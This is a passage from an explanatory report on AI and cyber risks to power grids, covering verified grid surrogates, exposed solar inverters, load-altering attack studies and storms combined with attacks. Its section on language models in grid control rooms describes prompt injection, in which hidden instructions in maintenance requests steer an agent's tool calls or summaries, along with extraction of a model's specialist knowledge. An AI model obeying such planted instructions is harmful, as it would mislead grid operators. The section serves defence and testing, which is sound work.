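| 793 buses | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The "worst found" figures come from 5,000 test cases. On the largest grid, the new training cut the proven limit from 382,000 MW to 466 MW, but the worst violation found in testing was about 75 MW both before and after. The whole grid uses about 13,200 MW, so the original limit mostly reflected the difficulty of proving anything about an ordinary neural network. The new training clearly made the networks easier to verify, but it is less clear how much safer it made them, because on the two smaller grids the worst violation found in testing rose slightly.

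The results for lines were stronger. On the 57-bus grid, the verifier proved that the second design's predictions overload no line for any combination of loads in the range. On the other grids, the proven worst overload fell to between a seventh and an eighteenth of its original value. On the 793-bus grid, the proven limit on voltage violations fell from 53 per unit to 0.35, but a voltage that might be beyond its limit by 35% of nominal is still unacceptable on a real grid.

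Some proofs remained loose because the verifier ran out of time. It had 100 seconds for each limit on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones. With the first design, narrowing the range of loads brought nearly all the proven violations close to zero. This did not work for the second design, because its equations multiply voltages and currents together and are hard to bound even over a tiny range. The verifier could not cover the first design's line flows, because they come from a separate program that repeats its calculation until it reaches a solution.

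The second design also had trouble matching demand at individual buses. On the 793-bus grid, it matched an average of 89.5% of active power at individual loads after ordinary training, but only 84.9% after the new training. Errors at different buses partly cancelled, so the grid's total was within 1.3% of demand. A proof about such a network describes a grid state that differs somewhat from the real one, even when the inputs are correct.

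Giraud and colleagues suggest that software could cap any plant setting at its limit. This is easy, but another plant would then have to supply the missing power, which could change the flows on the lines.

### Language models that read grid documents

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the attacker writes to the model as a user, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email, database record or other content that the model reads. Indirect injection is the greater concern for a control room because its tools may read reports from outside companies.

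An attacker can also give the model false information without hidden instructions. For example, a maintenance request could contain a false date for a line's return to service. That would be bad data, while hidden text instructing the model to leave the request out of its summary would be prompt injection. The difference affects which defences work, because a model that ignored every instruction in documents would still accept the false date unless another of the utility's records contradicted it.

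Li, Yang and Sun (2024), in *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid*, tested two attacks on popular language models using real grid data. They fed bad data to the models and extracted specialist knowledge the models had been given for their task. Extracting this knowledge would not disturb the grid directly, but it could help an attacker who needs to know how a network is laid out or how its operators respond to problems. The models of 2024 are long out of date, so the tests are weak evidence of how often the same attacks would succeed now.

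A hidden instruction could do more harm if the tool is an agent that can call other software than if it only gives advice. *The Claws in Plain Sight* explains that such an instruction can influence which program the agent calls, what values it enters and how it interprets the results. In a tool made of many small agents, such as California ISO's Genie, one agent's output may become another's input, so a hidden instruction could affect later steps that never use the original document.

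*Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), a survey of attacks that use language models, reports that researchers are particularly concerned about prompt injection against control-room assistants. Their concern is based mainly on how language models work and on tests outside control rooms. A vendor could test its own tool by adding harmless hidden instructions to old maintenance requests and counting how often the tool's output changes.

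### From test grids to control rooms

Real transmission grids have thousands of buses, and results from a 14-bus grid may not apply to them. A larger model has more inputs, so small changes can add up to a bigger error, but an attacker also has to alter more data without being noticed. White-box tests assume that the attacker has stolen or reconstructed the model, so they help find weaknesses but not estimate how likely an attack is.

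Most tests also leave out the conditions in which operators most need help. Xie's review, *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, finds that many studies rely on limited historical data or idealised simulations and pay too little attention to changes in the network, delayed messages, failed sensors and rare combinations of faults. Parker's surrogate, for example, trained only on cases with every line in service. Its accuracy on the intact grid would not show how accurate it would be after a storm brought down several lines, and a proof for the intact grid would no longer apply. To meet the N-1 criterion, engineers would need proofs that also cover the loss of any single major component.

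Real operators can also compare weather data from different suppliers, reject implausible loads and keep plants in reserve, but most of these experiments omit such checks. A conventional physics check on a surrogate's answer would expose the errors that Parker found, and the surrogate could still save time. On the 793-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues' design with a conventional power flow calculation was still 140 times as fast as ordinary optimal power flow. Their design without that calculation was about 60,000 times as fast, but few dispatch decisions would need the extra speed.

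A physics check is reliable only if its data is accurate. Xia (2026) found in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* that a safety check that reads the same telemetry as the AI shares the AI's errors.

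## How exposed solar inverters, batteries and flexible loads are

Attackers who can switch enough equipment on or off can disturb a grid without deceiving its software. Batteries, car chargers, heat pumps and solar inverters (which convert the direct current from panels into alternating current) increasingly take commands over the internet. Internet scans have found tens of thousands of solar devices that anyone online can contact. In simulations, an attacker who controlled a few per cent of a country's demand could sometimes force the grid to cut off customers. Causing a wider blackout usually required control of far more power, or good knowledge of the grid's weak points.

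### What the scan measured

In *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026) found 66,379 internet hosts (devices or servers with a public address) belonging to solar equipment in over 150 countries. The hosts include inverters, gateways that monitor them, and portals that manage many sites. At least 11,826 of the hosts were associated with known vulnerabilities.

The researchers used records from Censys, a service that contacts public internet addresses and stores the replies. They searched these records for product names and phrases from the manuals of 34 manufacturers, which produced 166,000 candidates. Many were sales pages, cameras or university websites, so a language model sorted the candidates and hand-written rules corrected its common mistakes. The researchers then trained a faster classifier on the results and ran it on 1.8 million candidates from a second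 search four months later, which covered 96 manufacturers.

In a manual check, 99 of 100 hosts that the classifier had accepted were solar equipment, as were 2 of 100 that it had rejected. The paper concludes that the classifier caught 98% of solar hosts, but that figure doesn't account for the classifier rejecting far more hosts than it accepted. If 2% of the 1.7 million rejected hosts were solar equipment, the scan missed about 35,000. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, but the true number of solar hosts is probably higher than 66,379.

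An attacker can't necessarily control an exposed device. About 95% of the hosts had a management web page, but the page may ask for a password, and a scan doesn't show how strong that password is. Only 4.8% were reachable through Modbus, an old industrial protocol that normally requires no password and can be used to change an inverter's output.

The vulnerability count is also uncertain. Raymaker and colleagues looked up each device's visible software version in public lists of security flaws. The count may include devices that aren't vulnerable, because some manufacturers fix a flaw without changing the version number and some devices have the faulty feature turned off. It also leaves out vulnerable devices that don't reveal their version.

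About 64% of the hosts found in the first search appeared again four months later, which gives attackers plenty of time. Manufacturers can reduce the exposure. Enphase told the researchers it had been working to take its devices off the open internet, and the number of Enphase devices they found fell from 451 to 394.

More than half of the hosts had no recognisable brand. Many seemed to have been set up by installers or other companies that combine equipment from several manufacturers, so secure factory settings would not be enough to protect them. Import rules would not be enough either, because an installer could still connect a trusted device to the open internet. This applies to an American executive order of August 2026 under either of two readings. Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*, says it lets the energy secretary prohibit transactions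 with foreign suppliers judged to be a security risk. Colthorpe (2026), in *Trump cites 'unusual and extraordinary threat' in executive order*, describes it as an outright ban on importing inverters, transformers and grid batteries.

### From exposed devices to grid impact

To estimate what attackers could do with exposed devices, Raymaker and colleagues studied Oahu, a Hawaiian island with a lot of solar power and no link to another grid. They checked 571 exposed devices by hand for serious weaknesses, such as control pages without a password, and used satellite images to confirm that each site had solar panels. Together the devices could generate 41.1 MW, an average of 72 kW each, which is closer to the size of a school's system than a house's. They added the devices to a widely used artificial model of the island's grid, which has 37 buses and a peak demand of 1,100 MW.

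For each line and bus, a program then searched for the worst that an attacker could do there by controlling all the devices at once. Inverters can supply or absorb reactive power, so an attacker can use them to push voltage up or down. The attacker could overload 6 of the 89 lines, by up to 12%. At 18 buses, the attacker could pull the voltage below 80% of its nominal value, when the lower limit is 90%. (The paper's introduction describes the 18 buses only as more than 10% below nominal.)

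No single attack would cause all of these worst cases. An attacker who controlled only 30% of the devices' capacity could still overload four lines but could not push any voltage below the limit.

The calculation assumes the attacker knows the grid perfectly, so real attacks would probably achieve less. It also leaves out changes in frequency and the protection that cuts off some customers when voltage is low. The voltage drops are surprisingly large for such a small attack. At peak demand, the model's customers draw about 360 megavolt-amperes of reactive power, and the hijacked inverters could add only about 41. This suggests the model grid was already short of voltage support, so the result needs checking on other models.

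Oahu is also unusual in having nearly 1% of all the exposed hosts found worldwide, with only about a million people. If every host in the scan averaged 72 kilowatts, they would total 4.8 gigawatts (GW), or about 0.2% of the world's solar capacity. Most large grids therefore have much less exposed solar power, relative to their size, than Oahu.

### How fast the frequency falls

On a large grid, the main concern is usually frequency. The earlier formula for how fast it first falls, in hertz per second, is often written as

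ΔP × f₀ / (2 × H × S)

Here ΔP is the shortfall in supply, f₀ is the normal frequency and H × S is the energy in the rotors. S is the combined rating of the spinning generators, in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), and H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the rotors' energy could supply that rating. If a 50 Hz grid has 30 GVA of generators with an H of 4 seconds, and it suddenly loses 1.5 GW, the frequency falls by

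1.5 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 30) = 0.31 Hz per second

The formula is the same whatever causes the shortfall. The 1.5 GW could be a failed power station, a group of solar farms switched off by a hacker, or 200,000 car chargers switched on by one. At first, the only difference is that a failed power station also removes the inertia of its own rotor. If that left 28.5 GVA of generators, the frequency would fall at 0.33 Hz per second. Later, the difference may be greater because an attacker can repeat or reverse the change.

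If nothing reacted, the frequency would pass 49.5 Hz, the lower legal limit in Britain, after 1.6 seconds, and 48.8 Hz after 3.8 seconds. Batteries can respond within about a second, ahead of the automatic controls at power plants. If the frequency still falls to 48.8 Hz, relays start disconnecting customers. Slower reserves then return the frequency to 50 Hz within minutes. If these measures fail and the frequency reaches about 47.5 Hz, large power stations disconnect to protect themselves and the whole grid may collapse.

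The relays that protect many small generators can make the shortfall worse. They disconnect a generator when frequency changes rapidly, because this can mean that it has lost its connection to the main grid. Britain's limit used to be 0.125 Hz per second, so a fall of 0.31 Hz per second could have disconnected small generators when the grid needed them. Britain has been raising the limit to 0.5 or 1 Hz per second.

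### Simulated attacks in Britain and Sweden

In a load-altering attack, a hacker takes over many devices and suddenly changes how much power they use. In *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025) simulated such attacks on a 36-zone model of Britain's transmission grid, published by the grid's operator, with a demand of about 40 GW. They switched on extra demand near London and increased it until the frequency passed each of three limits. The table shows how much extra demand this took without batteries and with 500 MW of batteries, set to reach full power when the frequency was either 0.5 or 0.2 Hz from normal.

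| Battery support | Attack needed to reach 49.8 Hz | 49.5 Hz | 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 660 MW | 900 MW | 1,027 MW |
| Full power at 0.5 Hz from normal | 679 MW | 972 MW | 1,541 MW |
| Full power at 0.2 Hz from normal | 1,027 MW | 1,376 MW | 1,541 MW |

Without batteries, an attack on 2.6% of demand would make the grid start cutting off customers. That much demand equals about 150,000 home car chargers drawing 7 kilowatts each. Adding 500 megawatts of batteries raised the threshold by half.

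The thresholds without batteries are probably too low for the real grid. Britain's operator must hold enough reserve to keep the frequency within its legal limits after a sudden loss of 1,320 MW, but in the model the frequency left those limits at 900 MW. In the case without batteries, the frequency also took well over a minute to reach 48.8 Hz. This slow decline suggests that the model's power plants ran out of reserve, and a real operator would have had some time to find more.

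Myrén, Afzal and Asplund (2025), in *The Dark Side of Flexibility*, studied what would happen if hackers took over flexible resources in Sweden, such as batteries and heat pumps that companies control remotely to help balance the grid. They used a very simple nine-bus model and scaled it to Sweden. To check it, they compared it with three real disturbances:

| Real disturbance | Size | Share of average generation | Lowest frequency |
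|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant failure, 2011 | 1,400 MW | 8% | 49.36 Hz |
| Fault on a power link to Germany, February 2023 | 1,675 MW | 9.4% | 49.41 Hz |
| Maintenance failure, April 2023 | 2,130 MW | 12% | 49.3 Hz |

In the model, attacks that raised demand by the same shares lowered the frequency to between about 49.17 and 49.4 Hz, close to what happened on the real grid. The model recovered in about 12 seconds, while the real grid took about 30. Alternately raising and lowering demand caused larger swings, but they did not keep growing.

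Myrén and colleagues conclude that such attacks were already feasible in 2025, when Sweden had an estimated 1,747 MW of flexible resources. But an attacker would have needed to control 80% of them to match the smallest of the three disturbances. The real grid survived all three, and in April 2023 the frequency stayed well above the 48.8 Hz at which automatic disconnection starts. The threat could grow quickly, since a Swedish forecast puts flexible resources at 8,000 MW by 2030. More than half of that would be hydrogen production, which might be concentrated in fewer, larger sites that are easier to guard.

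Continental Europe's grid is much larger and harder to disturb. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker would need 2 to 3.5 times the grid's fastest reserve to pull the frequency down to 49 Hz, where automatic disconnection begins. With a reserve of 3 GW, that is 6 to 10.5 GW, or roughly 0.9 to 1.5 million car chargers. The wind and solar farms that hackers reached in Poland had a capacity of about 1.2 GW.

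### The dispute over grid protections

Researchers have argued about load-altering attacks since 2018, when *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor) reported that hijacked air conditioners and water heaters could cause large blackouts. In one simulation, a 1% rise in demand set off 263 line failures in a model of the Polish grid and affected 86% of its load. In another, a 30% rise disconnected every generator in a simplified model of western North America.

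Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, tested similar attacks on a detailed model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 buses and about 82 GW of demand. They included the equipment that protects generators and lines. Each attack was spread evenly across the grid:

| Change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | 0.8 million | Frequency fell from 60 to 59.875 Hz and no protection acted |
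| 10% rise | 8 million | Relays cut off 5% of demand and the frequency stabilised |
| 30% rise | 24 million | Relays cut off up to 25% of demand and parts of the grid drifted to different frequencies |
| 30% fall | 24 million | Relays disconnected 25% of generation and the frequency returned to near 60 Hz |

Huang and colleagues give two main reasons for the difference. The earlier simulations left out the relays that cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. They also removed each line as soon as it exceeded its rating, although real lines can carry moderate overloads for a while. Huang and colleagues also doubt that the Polish model met the N-1 criterion. To meet it, Texas keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together. At the time, 1% of its peak demand was only about 700 MW.

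The protections contained these attacks, but cutting off 5% of demand on this grid still means disconnecting customers who are using about 4,100 MW. Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who raised demand and then lowered it sharply. The frequency levelled off at 61.7 Hz, just below the 61.8 Hz at which generators disconnect immediately. But generators in the study were also set to disconnect after 30 seconds above 61.6 Hz, so this attack may have come closer to causing a wider failure than the paper implies.

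The simulations assume that every relay works as designed, but about 6% of relay operations in 2024 went wrong, according to the NERC figures given earlier. Communication failures could add to the problem. Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* that frequency control and load shedding can depend on communication networks, and they built a simulator that models these networks together with the grid.

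Cardenas also co-wrote the main reply to the 2019 paper. In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) agree that protections stop most attacks spread evenly across a grid. In their simulations of a 39-bus model of New England, such attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time. Attacks concentrated where the grid was already close to voltage problems succeeded far more often, with fewer devices. Load shedding helped less against these attacks because it cut demand everywhere instead of where power was short. However, only a handful of the 9,139 possible combinations of three buses worked well, so an attacker would need good information about the grid and enough hijacked devices in the right places.

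*MaDIoT 3.0* (Rodríguez-Pérez, Matanza and colleagues, 2025) also found that adding demand is more likely to disrupt the grid when it is concentrated at fewer buses. The study used a simplified European grid with 15.6 GW of demand and counted an attack as successful if it triggered any protection, even one that cut off few customers. Adding 1,500 MW of demand at three randomly chosen buses in the southern area succeeded 12.5% of the time, while spreading the same demand over six buses never succeeded. When the attacker also switched off 546 MW of local solar power, the six-bus attack succeeded 38.8% of the time, and in the worst case about 15% of demand lost power. In most cases, the weak point was voltage rather than frequency.

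These results suggest that total megawatts are a poor measure of the danger. In the Oahu study, Raymaker and colleagues argue that attacks through solar inverters need far fewer devices than attacks through appliances because inverters can also control reactive power. But part of the difference is due to scale. Oahu's grid is about 75 times smaller than the one Huang and colleagues studied, and each solar system produces as much power as dozens of air conditioners use.

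### Why identical devices can fail together

Internet scans find only devices that anyone can contact directly. Many batteries and chargers instead take commands from a cloud platform run by the manufacturer or by a company that trades their power. An attacker who takes over the platform can control every device connected to it, even if none appears in a scan. Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* reports that a small number of platforms control the large batteries in Texas and Britain, and that several of them each dispatch hundreds of megawatts.

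Central control by AI adds a way for many devices to fail together without an attack. Suppose a million home batteries each choose their own output, and each is typically wrong by 1 kW. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, leaving a total error of typically about 1 MW. If one model controls all the batteries and makes the same 1 kW error in each, the total error is 1,000 MW. A wrong price forecast could cause this kind of shared error by making every battery start charging in the same five minutes.

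Dividing batteries among platforms with different software limits how much power a single attack can take over. Suppose 2,000 MW of batteries depend on one platform, and hackers have a 2% chance of taking it over in a given year. If ten platforms each controlled 200 MW and faced the same 2% chance, the chance of hackers taking over at least one would rise to 18%. The average amount of power hijacked would stay at 40 MW a year. But a typical attack would affect only 200 MW, which ordinary reserves can cover, while losing 2,000 MW at once would exceed the largest loss Britain's grid is required to withstand.

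This benefit depends on the platforms being independent. Ten companies' systems could still fail together if they use the same cloud provider, inverter software or AI model. The scan found the most common brand, SMA, on only 8.8% of exposed hosts, but SMA software accounted for 40% of the hosts associated with known vulnerabilities. Variety can also delay fixes, because small manufacturers may be slow to update their devices, whereas a large one can fix thousands with one update.

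Devices could also limit the damage by responding at different times. When Maksud and Lakshminarayana spread a 1,541 MW attack over five seconds, the frequency took 85 seconds instead of 28 to fall to 48.8 Hz. Short delays built into chargers and heat pumps would give reserves more time to respond. Batteries that provide emergency power cannot wait as long, because the grid relies on their speed.

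Operators may find it hard to tell an attack on batteries from a fault. Sudden changes in output are a poor sign of an attack because they are normal for batteries that help control frequency. Rafael Narezzi, who runs the security company Centrii, told Help Net Security that a better sign is whether the batteries' output counteracts a disturbance or worsens it. This check would also reveal an AI controller that worsened a disturbance by mistake.

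### Vendors' damage estimates

Centrii estimates a 92% chance of a major attack on batteries by 2031, according to Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as 'billion-dollar-blackouts' loom* (2026). It estimates that such an attack could cause £2–10 billion of damage in Britain and $12–65 billion in Texas. Centrii sells risk assessments to energy companies, so it benefits if they take the threat seriously.

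The 92% comes from 10,000 simulations, but running more simulations does not make their assumptions more accurate. Help Net Security points out that Centrii assumed a success rate for hackers and 15% annual growth in their abilities. No attack of this kind has happened, so these assumptions can't be checked against real cases.

The number of batteries an attacker would need to destabilise a grid is also doubtful. Centrii says 1,500 batteries of 1 MW each could destabilise Texas, but elsewhere it says 11 to 21 batteries of 2 MW could do the same to a regional grid. Help Net Security found no explanation that reconciles the two figures. The Texas batteries total 1,500 MW, well below the state's 2,700 MW reserve. They could exceed this reserve only if nearly all of them switched from full discharge to full charge, a change of up to 3,000 MW. Even then, the relays that Huang and colleagues simulated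 would probably cut off some customers before the whole grid failed. The British figure of 400 batteries is more plausible because they total about 2 GW, slightly more than the 1.8 GW loss that the grid is designed to survive in rare cases.

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* calculates that a blackout would have to affect about 100 million people for a week to cause $100 billion of damage, or roughly $140 per person per day. At that rate, Centrii's damage estimates for Texas would mean that all 30 million people in its scenario lost power for between 3 and 15 days. Its estimates for Britain would mean a national blackout of between 7 hours and a day and a half. Restarting a collapsed grid can take days, but Narezzi says the attack would not damage the batteries, so a two-week outage in Texas would need some other explanation.

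## What happens when a storm, a failure and an attack coincide

Most studies of attacks on grids assume that the grid is working normally when the attack begins. But an attacker can wait for bad weather, because forecasters announce heat waves and hurricanes in advance. The hackers in Poland struck during snow and freezing weather, though they may not have chosen the date for that reason. In simulations, attackers with the same resources do much more damage to a grid that is already under strain. Storms also make grid AI less accurate even without an attack, and they can hide the signs of one.

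### Why the damage does not simply add up

*Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (Avraam, Ceferino and Dvorkin, 2022) simulates a heat wave, a cyberattack and both together on a simplified model of New York State's grid. The heat wave raises demand by 9% everywhere. The attacker knows everything about the grid but has limited resources, and restricts the plants and lines that will leave the most demand unmet even after the operator's best response.

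The heat wave alone left nobody without power, and the attack alone caused a five-hour shortage that peaked at 253 MW. When the two coincided, the shortage lasted 11 hours and peaked at 722 MW. Unmet demand on Long Island rose from 4% to 13%, which affected almost 600,000 customers. If both shortages rose and fell in a similar way, the combined event left about six times as much energy undelivered as the attack alone.

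A heat wave and an attack can cause a larger shortage on the same day than they would in total on separate days, because both reduce the same spare capacity. Suppose an area can draw on 5,500 MW and uses 5,000 MW. A heat wave that raises demand by 9%, to 5,450 MW, causes no shortage. An attack that removes 750 MW of supply on a normal day leaves the area 250 MW short. If both happen on the same day, the area is 700 MW short, since the heat wave leaves only 50 MW spare to offset the lost supply. A transformer failure that removed 750 MW would have the same effect as the attack.

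Avraam and colleagues probably overstate what a real attacker could do, because they assume one with perfect knowledge and timing. But their simulated heat wave only raises demand. Real heat also reduces what power plants can produce and lines can carry, so the grid would have less spare capacity than in their model.

Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos (2026), in *GRID-MRI*, studied attacks that disconnect several plants within seconds. In a standard 39-bus test grid, they replaced 1,540 MW of conventional generation with nine solar plants and raised demand by 25% to represent winter. They based the attacks on the Polish incident. *Resilience Revisited* (2026), an earlier study with two of the same attacks, assumes that the attacker gets in through exposed devices and default passwords, as the hackers did in Poland.

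The researchers scored the grid's performance from 1 (normal) to 0 (complete failure), based on how far its frequency moved and how far the generators drifted out of step with each other. "Resilience loss" is the total shortfall in this score over time, so a loss of 1 equals one second of complete failure. They also simulated each plant's failure separately and added up the resilience losses, to estimate what the total would have been if the failures had not made each other worse.

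| Solar plants attacked | Power lost | Lowest frequency | Resilience loss | Loss from adding separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 MW | 59.96 Hz | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 1,115 MW | 58.80 Hz | 6.77 | 1.82 |
| 9 | 1,540 MW | 58.53 Hz | 9.45 | 2.31 |

The grid easily survived the loss of any single plant, but it collapsed when the attacker disconnected six or nine plants. The performance losses were 3.72 and 4.09 times the sum of the separate effects. These ratios depend partly on how long the simulation ran, because performance counts as zero for every second after a collapse. The paper doesn't mention relays that disconnect customers when the frequency falls, and such relays might have prevented the collapse.

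The attack on six plants removed about 15% of the test grid's demand. The Polish sites made up a much smaller share of Poland's grid, so the simulated collapse is consistent with CERT Polska's judgement that losing them all would not have destabilised it.

GRID-MRI is weaker evidence about the effect of weather. All three attacks took place under the same winter demand, so the results do not show whether the grid would have survived on a mild day. Ice, snow, wind and temperature were not part of the simulation either. They appear only in an overall index that the researchers calculated afterwards:

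index = severity × (1 + coordination) × (1 + weather) × (1 + costs and weak rules)

The index is 0.062 for an attack on one plant, 1.188 for six and 6.081 for nine. The nine-plant figure is the product of four factors, 0.971 × 1.756 × 1.783 × 2. The researchers set the last two factors to 1 for the smaller attacks, and doing the same for the largest would have given an index of about 1.7. They attribute 78% of the rise from 1.188 to 6.081 to weather, underinvestment and weak regulation, but that percentage follows from the factors they added. Nine solar plants are also unlikely to all be producing at full power on a snowy winter day.

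A storm that disconnected six plants within a few seconds would do as much harm as an attacker who did the same. But storms usually damage a grid over several hours, which lets operators adjust the dispatch after each loss to prepare for the next. An attacker can disconnect the plants too quickly for operators to make those adjustments.

### How a hurricane degrades grid AI

When a hurricane interrupts a model's data, the missing readings come from the places with the most damage, so they are not a random sample. Suppose a hurricane cuts off 300 MW of a city's 1,000 MW demand and stops the meters there from reporting. If the forecasting software fills each gap with the meter's last reading, it will still forecast 1,000 MW, and the dispatch will schedule 300 MW too much generation. If it fills the gaps with zeros, it will forecast too little demand wherever a meter has lost its data link but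 the customer still has power.

The storm also takes lines out of service, so a surrogate model trained only on the intact grid becomes unreliable. Engineers can add such outages to the training data, but they cannot cover every combination. A grid with 200 lines has 200 cases with one line out, 19,900 with two and about 1.3 million with three, and a major hurricane can take out far more than three lines.

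Demand can also move outside the range in a model's training data. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) defines a cold snap as three or more days whose minimum temperatures are among the coldest 5% for that month. The Texas freeze of February 2021 was about 8°C below that threshold. Across five grids, extreme weather made up only 6.2% to 9.8% of the hours in the test data, so a model could score well overall and still forecast poorly in those hours, when accuracy matters most.

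Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, measured how much less accurate demand forecasts become in extreme weather. They trained neural networks to forecast demand one hour ahead from the previous 24 hours of data. They used Texas demand and weather from 2018 to 2022 for training and tested the networks on 2024 and 2025, which included an Arctic outbreak and a severe heat wave.

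| Model | Average error, whole test period | Average error, 142 extreme events |
|---|---|---|
| Network suited to short patterns | 1.72% | 3.48% |
| Network suited to longer patterns | 1.28% | 2.61% |
| Weighted average of the two | 1.18% | 2.07% |

Each network's error roughly doubled. The weighted average did better, but its error still rose from 713 MW to 1,310 MW, about the output of a large power plant. Texas keeps more than that in reserve, so an average error of this size would not cause a blackout by itself, but it would leave less reserve for a simultaneous plant failure or attack.

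Errors would probably be larger for forecasts made a day ahead, when operators decide which plants to start. Those forecasts rely on predicted weather, whereas these networks had recent measurements. The researchers identified extreme events by unusual demand, so the 142 events were not necessarily all storms. Hurricane Beryl struck Texas during the test period, but the paper gives no separate figure for it.

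Penalising the networks for forecasts that strayed too far from the usual relationship between temperature and demand, or that changed too much from one hour to the next, reduced their typical error in extreme weather events by 14.7%. During a cold snap in December 2024, a version without these penalties briefly overestimated demand by about 3,100 MW.

The same penalties could make forecasts less accurate after a hurricane. The temperature rule assumes that customers are connected, but a hot day adds little air-conditioning load in a city without power. Training data from past blackouts has a similar flaw, because it records the electricity customers received, which can be far less than they wanted. The networks' training data included the 2021 freeze, when Texas cut power to millions of people. Unless engineers correct such records, a model could learn that demand falls in extreme cold.

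During Hurricane Beryl, utilities struggled to forecast demand while equipment was damaged, according to *Optimized SVR Framework for Electric Load Forecasting* (2025). Retraining a forecasting model during a storm is hard to do well. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) warns that few useful examples are available then, that correct demand values may arrive late, and that rapid updates can make a model unstable.

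Another approach is to give the model more information about what is happening. *ElecLoad* (2026) describes an AI agent that reads descriptions of events on the web, such as extreme weather or large sports matches, and estimates when each will affect demand and how demand will recover. This could help after a hurricane, when yesterday's demand is a poor guide to today's. But it would expose the forecast to false reports and prompt injection at a time when rumours are common and staff are too busy to check what the agent reads.

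AI has made hurricanes easier to predict. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Utilities can use the extra day to position repair crews, postpone maintenance and get more plants ready. But if they feed the forecast directly into dispatch, they depend on one more outside source, and an error in the predicted path could leave reserves in the wrong region.

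### Why a storm can hide an attack

Storms and attacks can both cause lost signals, strange readings and breakers that open unexpectedly. Staff who see these during a hurricane will usually be right to blame the weather, so an attack could go unnoticed.

Suppose that hackers are interfering with a utility's substations on one day in 10,000, and that a monitoring tool raises the alarm on 90% of those days. On calm days without an attack, it raises a false alarm one day in 1,000. An alarm on a calm day then has about an 8% chance of being real, which is high enough to justify an investigation. If damaged sensors and broken data links cause false alarms on one stormy day in five, an alarm during a storm has only about a 1 in 2,200 chance of being real. Even if hackers were ten times as likely to strike during storms, the chance would be only about 1 in 220. (All these figures are illustrative.)

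Staff can improve these odds by looking for signs that weather does not produce, such as changed passwords or deleted logs. Storm damage follows the storm's path, but an attack may affect every device of one brand, including those outside that path. A utility can make such comparisons only if the logs survive and someone has time to read them. At the smaller Polish heat plant, most of the logs did not survive.

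An operator who cannot tell which equipment to trust could rely less on the plants that seem most likely to be under attack. Sohag, Dina and Wollega (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning for Cyber-Physical Risk-Aware Power Grid Operations*, published a method along these lines in October 2026. A simple statistical model classifies measurements as normal or as signs of an attack. The researchers assign each of its mistakes to a generator and give it a cost, which can be higher for a missed attack than for a false alarm. The dispatch program then uses an adjusted cost for each generator:

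adjusted cost = operating cost + α × the generator's share of the total cost of mistakes

A larger α makes the program avoid risky generators more strongly. After each dispatch, the researchers retrain the classifier with more weight on the measurements that were most useful to it, and they repeat the process up to 100 times.

The method reduced total cost by at most 0.2% on one dataset and 0.07% on the other. It could not have shown an increase, because the program kept the cheapest result from all the rounds, including the starting point. The total also includes the artificial risk costs, so a lower total does not necessarily mean cheaper electricity. The method uses each generator's share of the mistakes, so a classifier that made half as many mistakes at every generator would leave the dispatch unchanged.

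The dispatch models had only two and seven generators, so the work is best read as an early attempt to connect attack detection with dispatch. The idea could do harm in a storm, because false alarms would make some healthy plants look risky and the program might reduce their output when the grid needed it.

### What industry exercises have found

Simulations leave out the people who have to respond. North America's power industry tests them every two years in GridEx, an exercise that E-ISAC runs. More than 370 organisations took part in the latest one, on 18 and 19 November 2025, up from about 250 in 2023 (Graham, 2025, *GridEx VIII*). E-ISAC also offered a shorter version for small utilities without the staff for the full exercise.

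*Controlled Chaos*, an account by Minnkota, an electricity cooperative that took part in the exercise, describes a scenario that combined malware from a fictional hostile country, misinformation, supply problems and attackers with chainsaws. In another part of the exercise, drones attacked a transformer station and the switchyard of a nuclear plant.

NERC released its report on the exercise on 2 March 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. Participants said that government agencies differed in their guidance on which drone detection equipment was legal. Utility Dive reports that American aviation rules treat drones like any other aircraft, so utilities can deal with one only after it has landed, which NERC says is often too late. NERC asked the American and Canadian governments to clarify which technology utilities may use and what help they can expect.

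The lessons from earlier exercises matter more for AI. After GridEx VI in 2021, participants agreed that losing communications would "essentially halt" grid restoration, Utility Dive reports. They called for basic but highly reliable backups. GridEx VII, in 2023, found that duplicate data links between control centres might share the same weaknesses. The American Public Power Association reports that the exercise also led to a recommendation to consider how to run the grid manually with very little data. Extra communications between control centres were among the most expensive recommendations. Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk* describes an alternative, a backup that carries only limited data.

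An AI dispatch system that needs hundreds of live inputs might not work at all over a backup link that carries only a few readings. A utility could test this in advance by running the system with only those readings, and could also check whether its operators can dispatch the grid without the system.

Exercises can expose confusion about who should do what, but they cannot show how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do, because the organisers write the scenario and the players know it is coming. Not all exercises include bad weather, but Avraam and colleagues mention two in which the US National Guard rehearsed for a cyberattack during extreme weather, with the city of Houston in 2018 and the state of Indiana in 2021.

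### Defences that help against every danger
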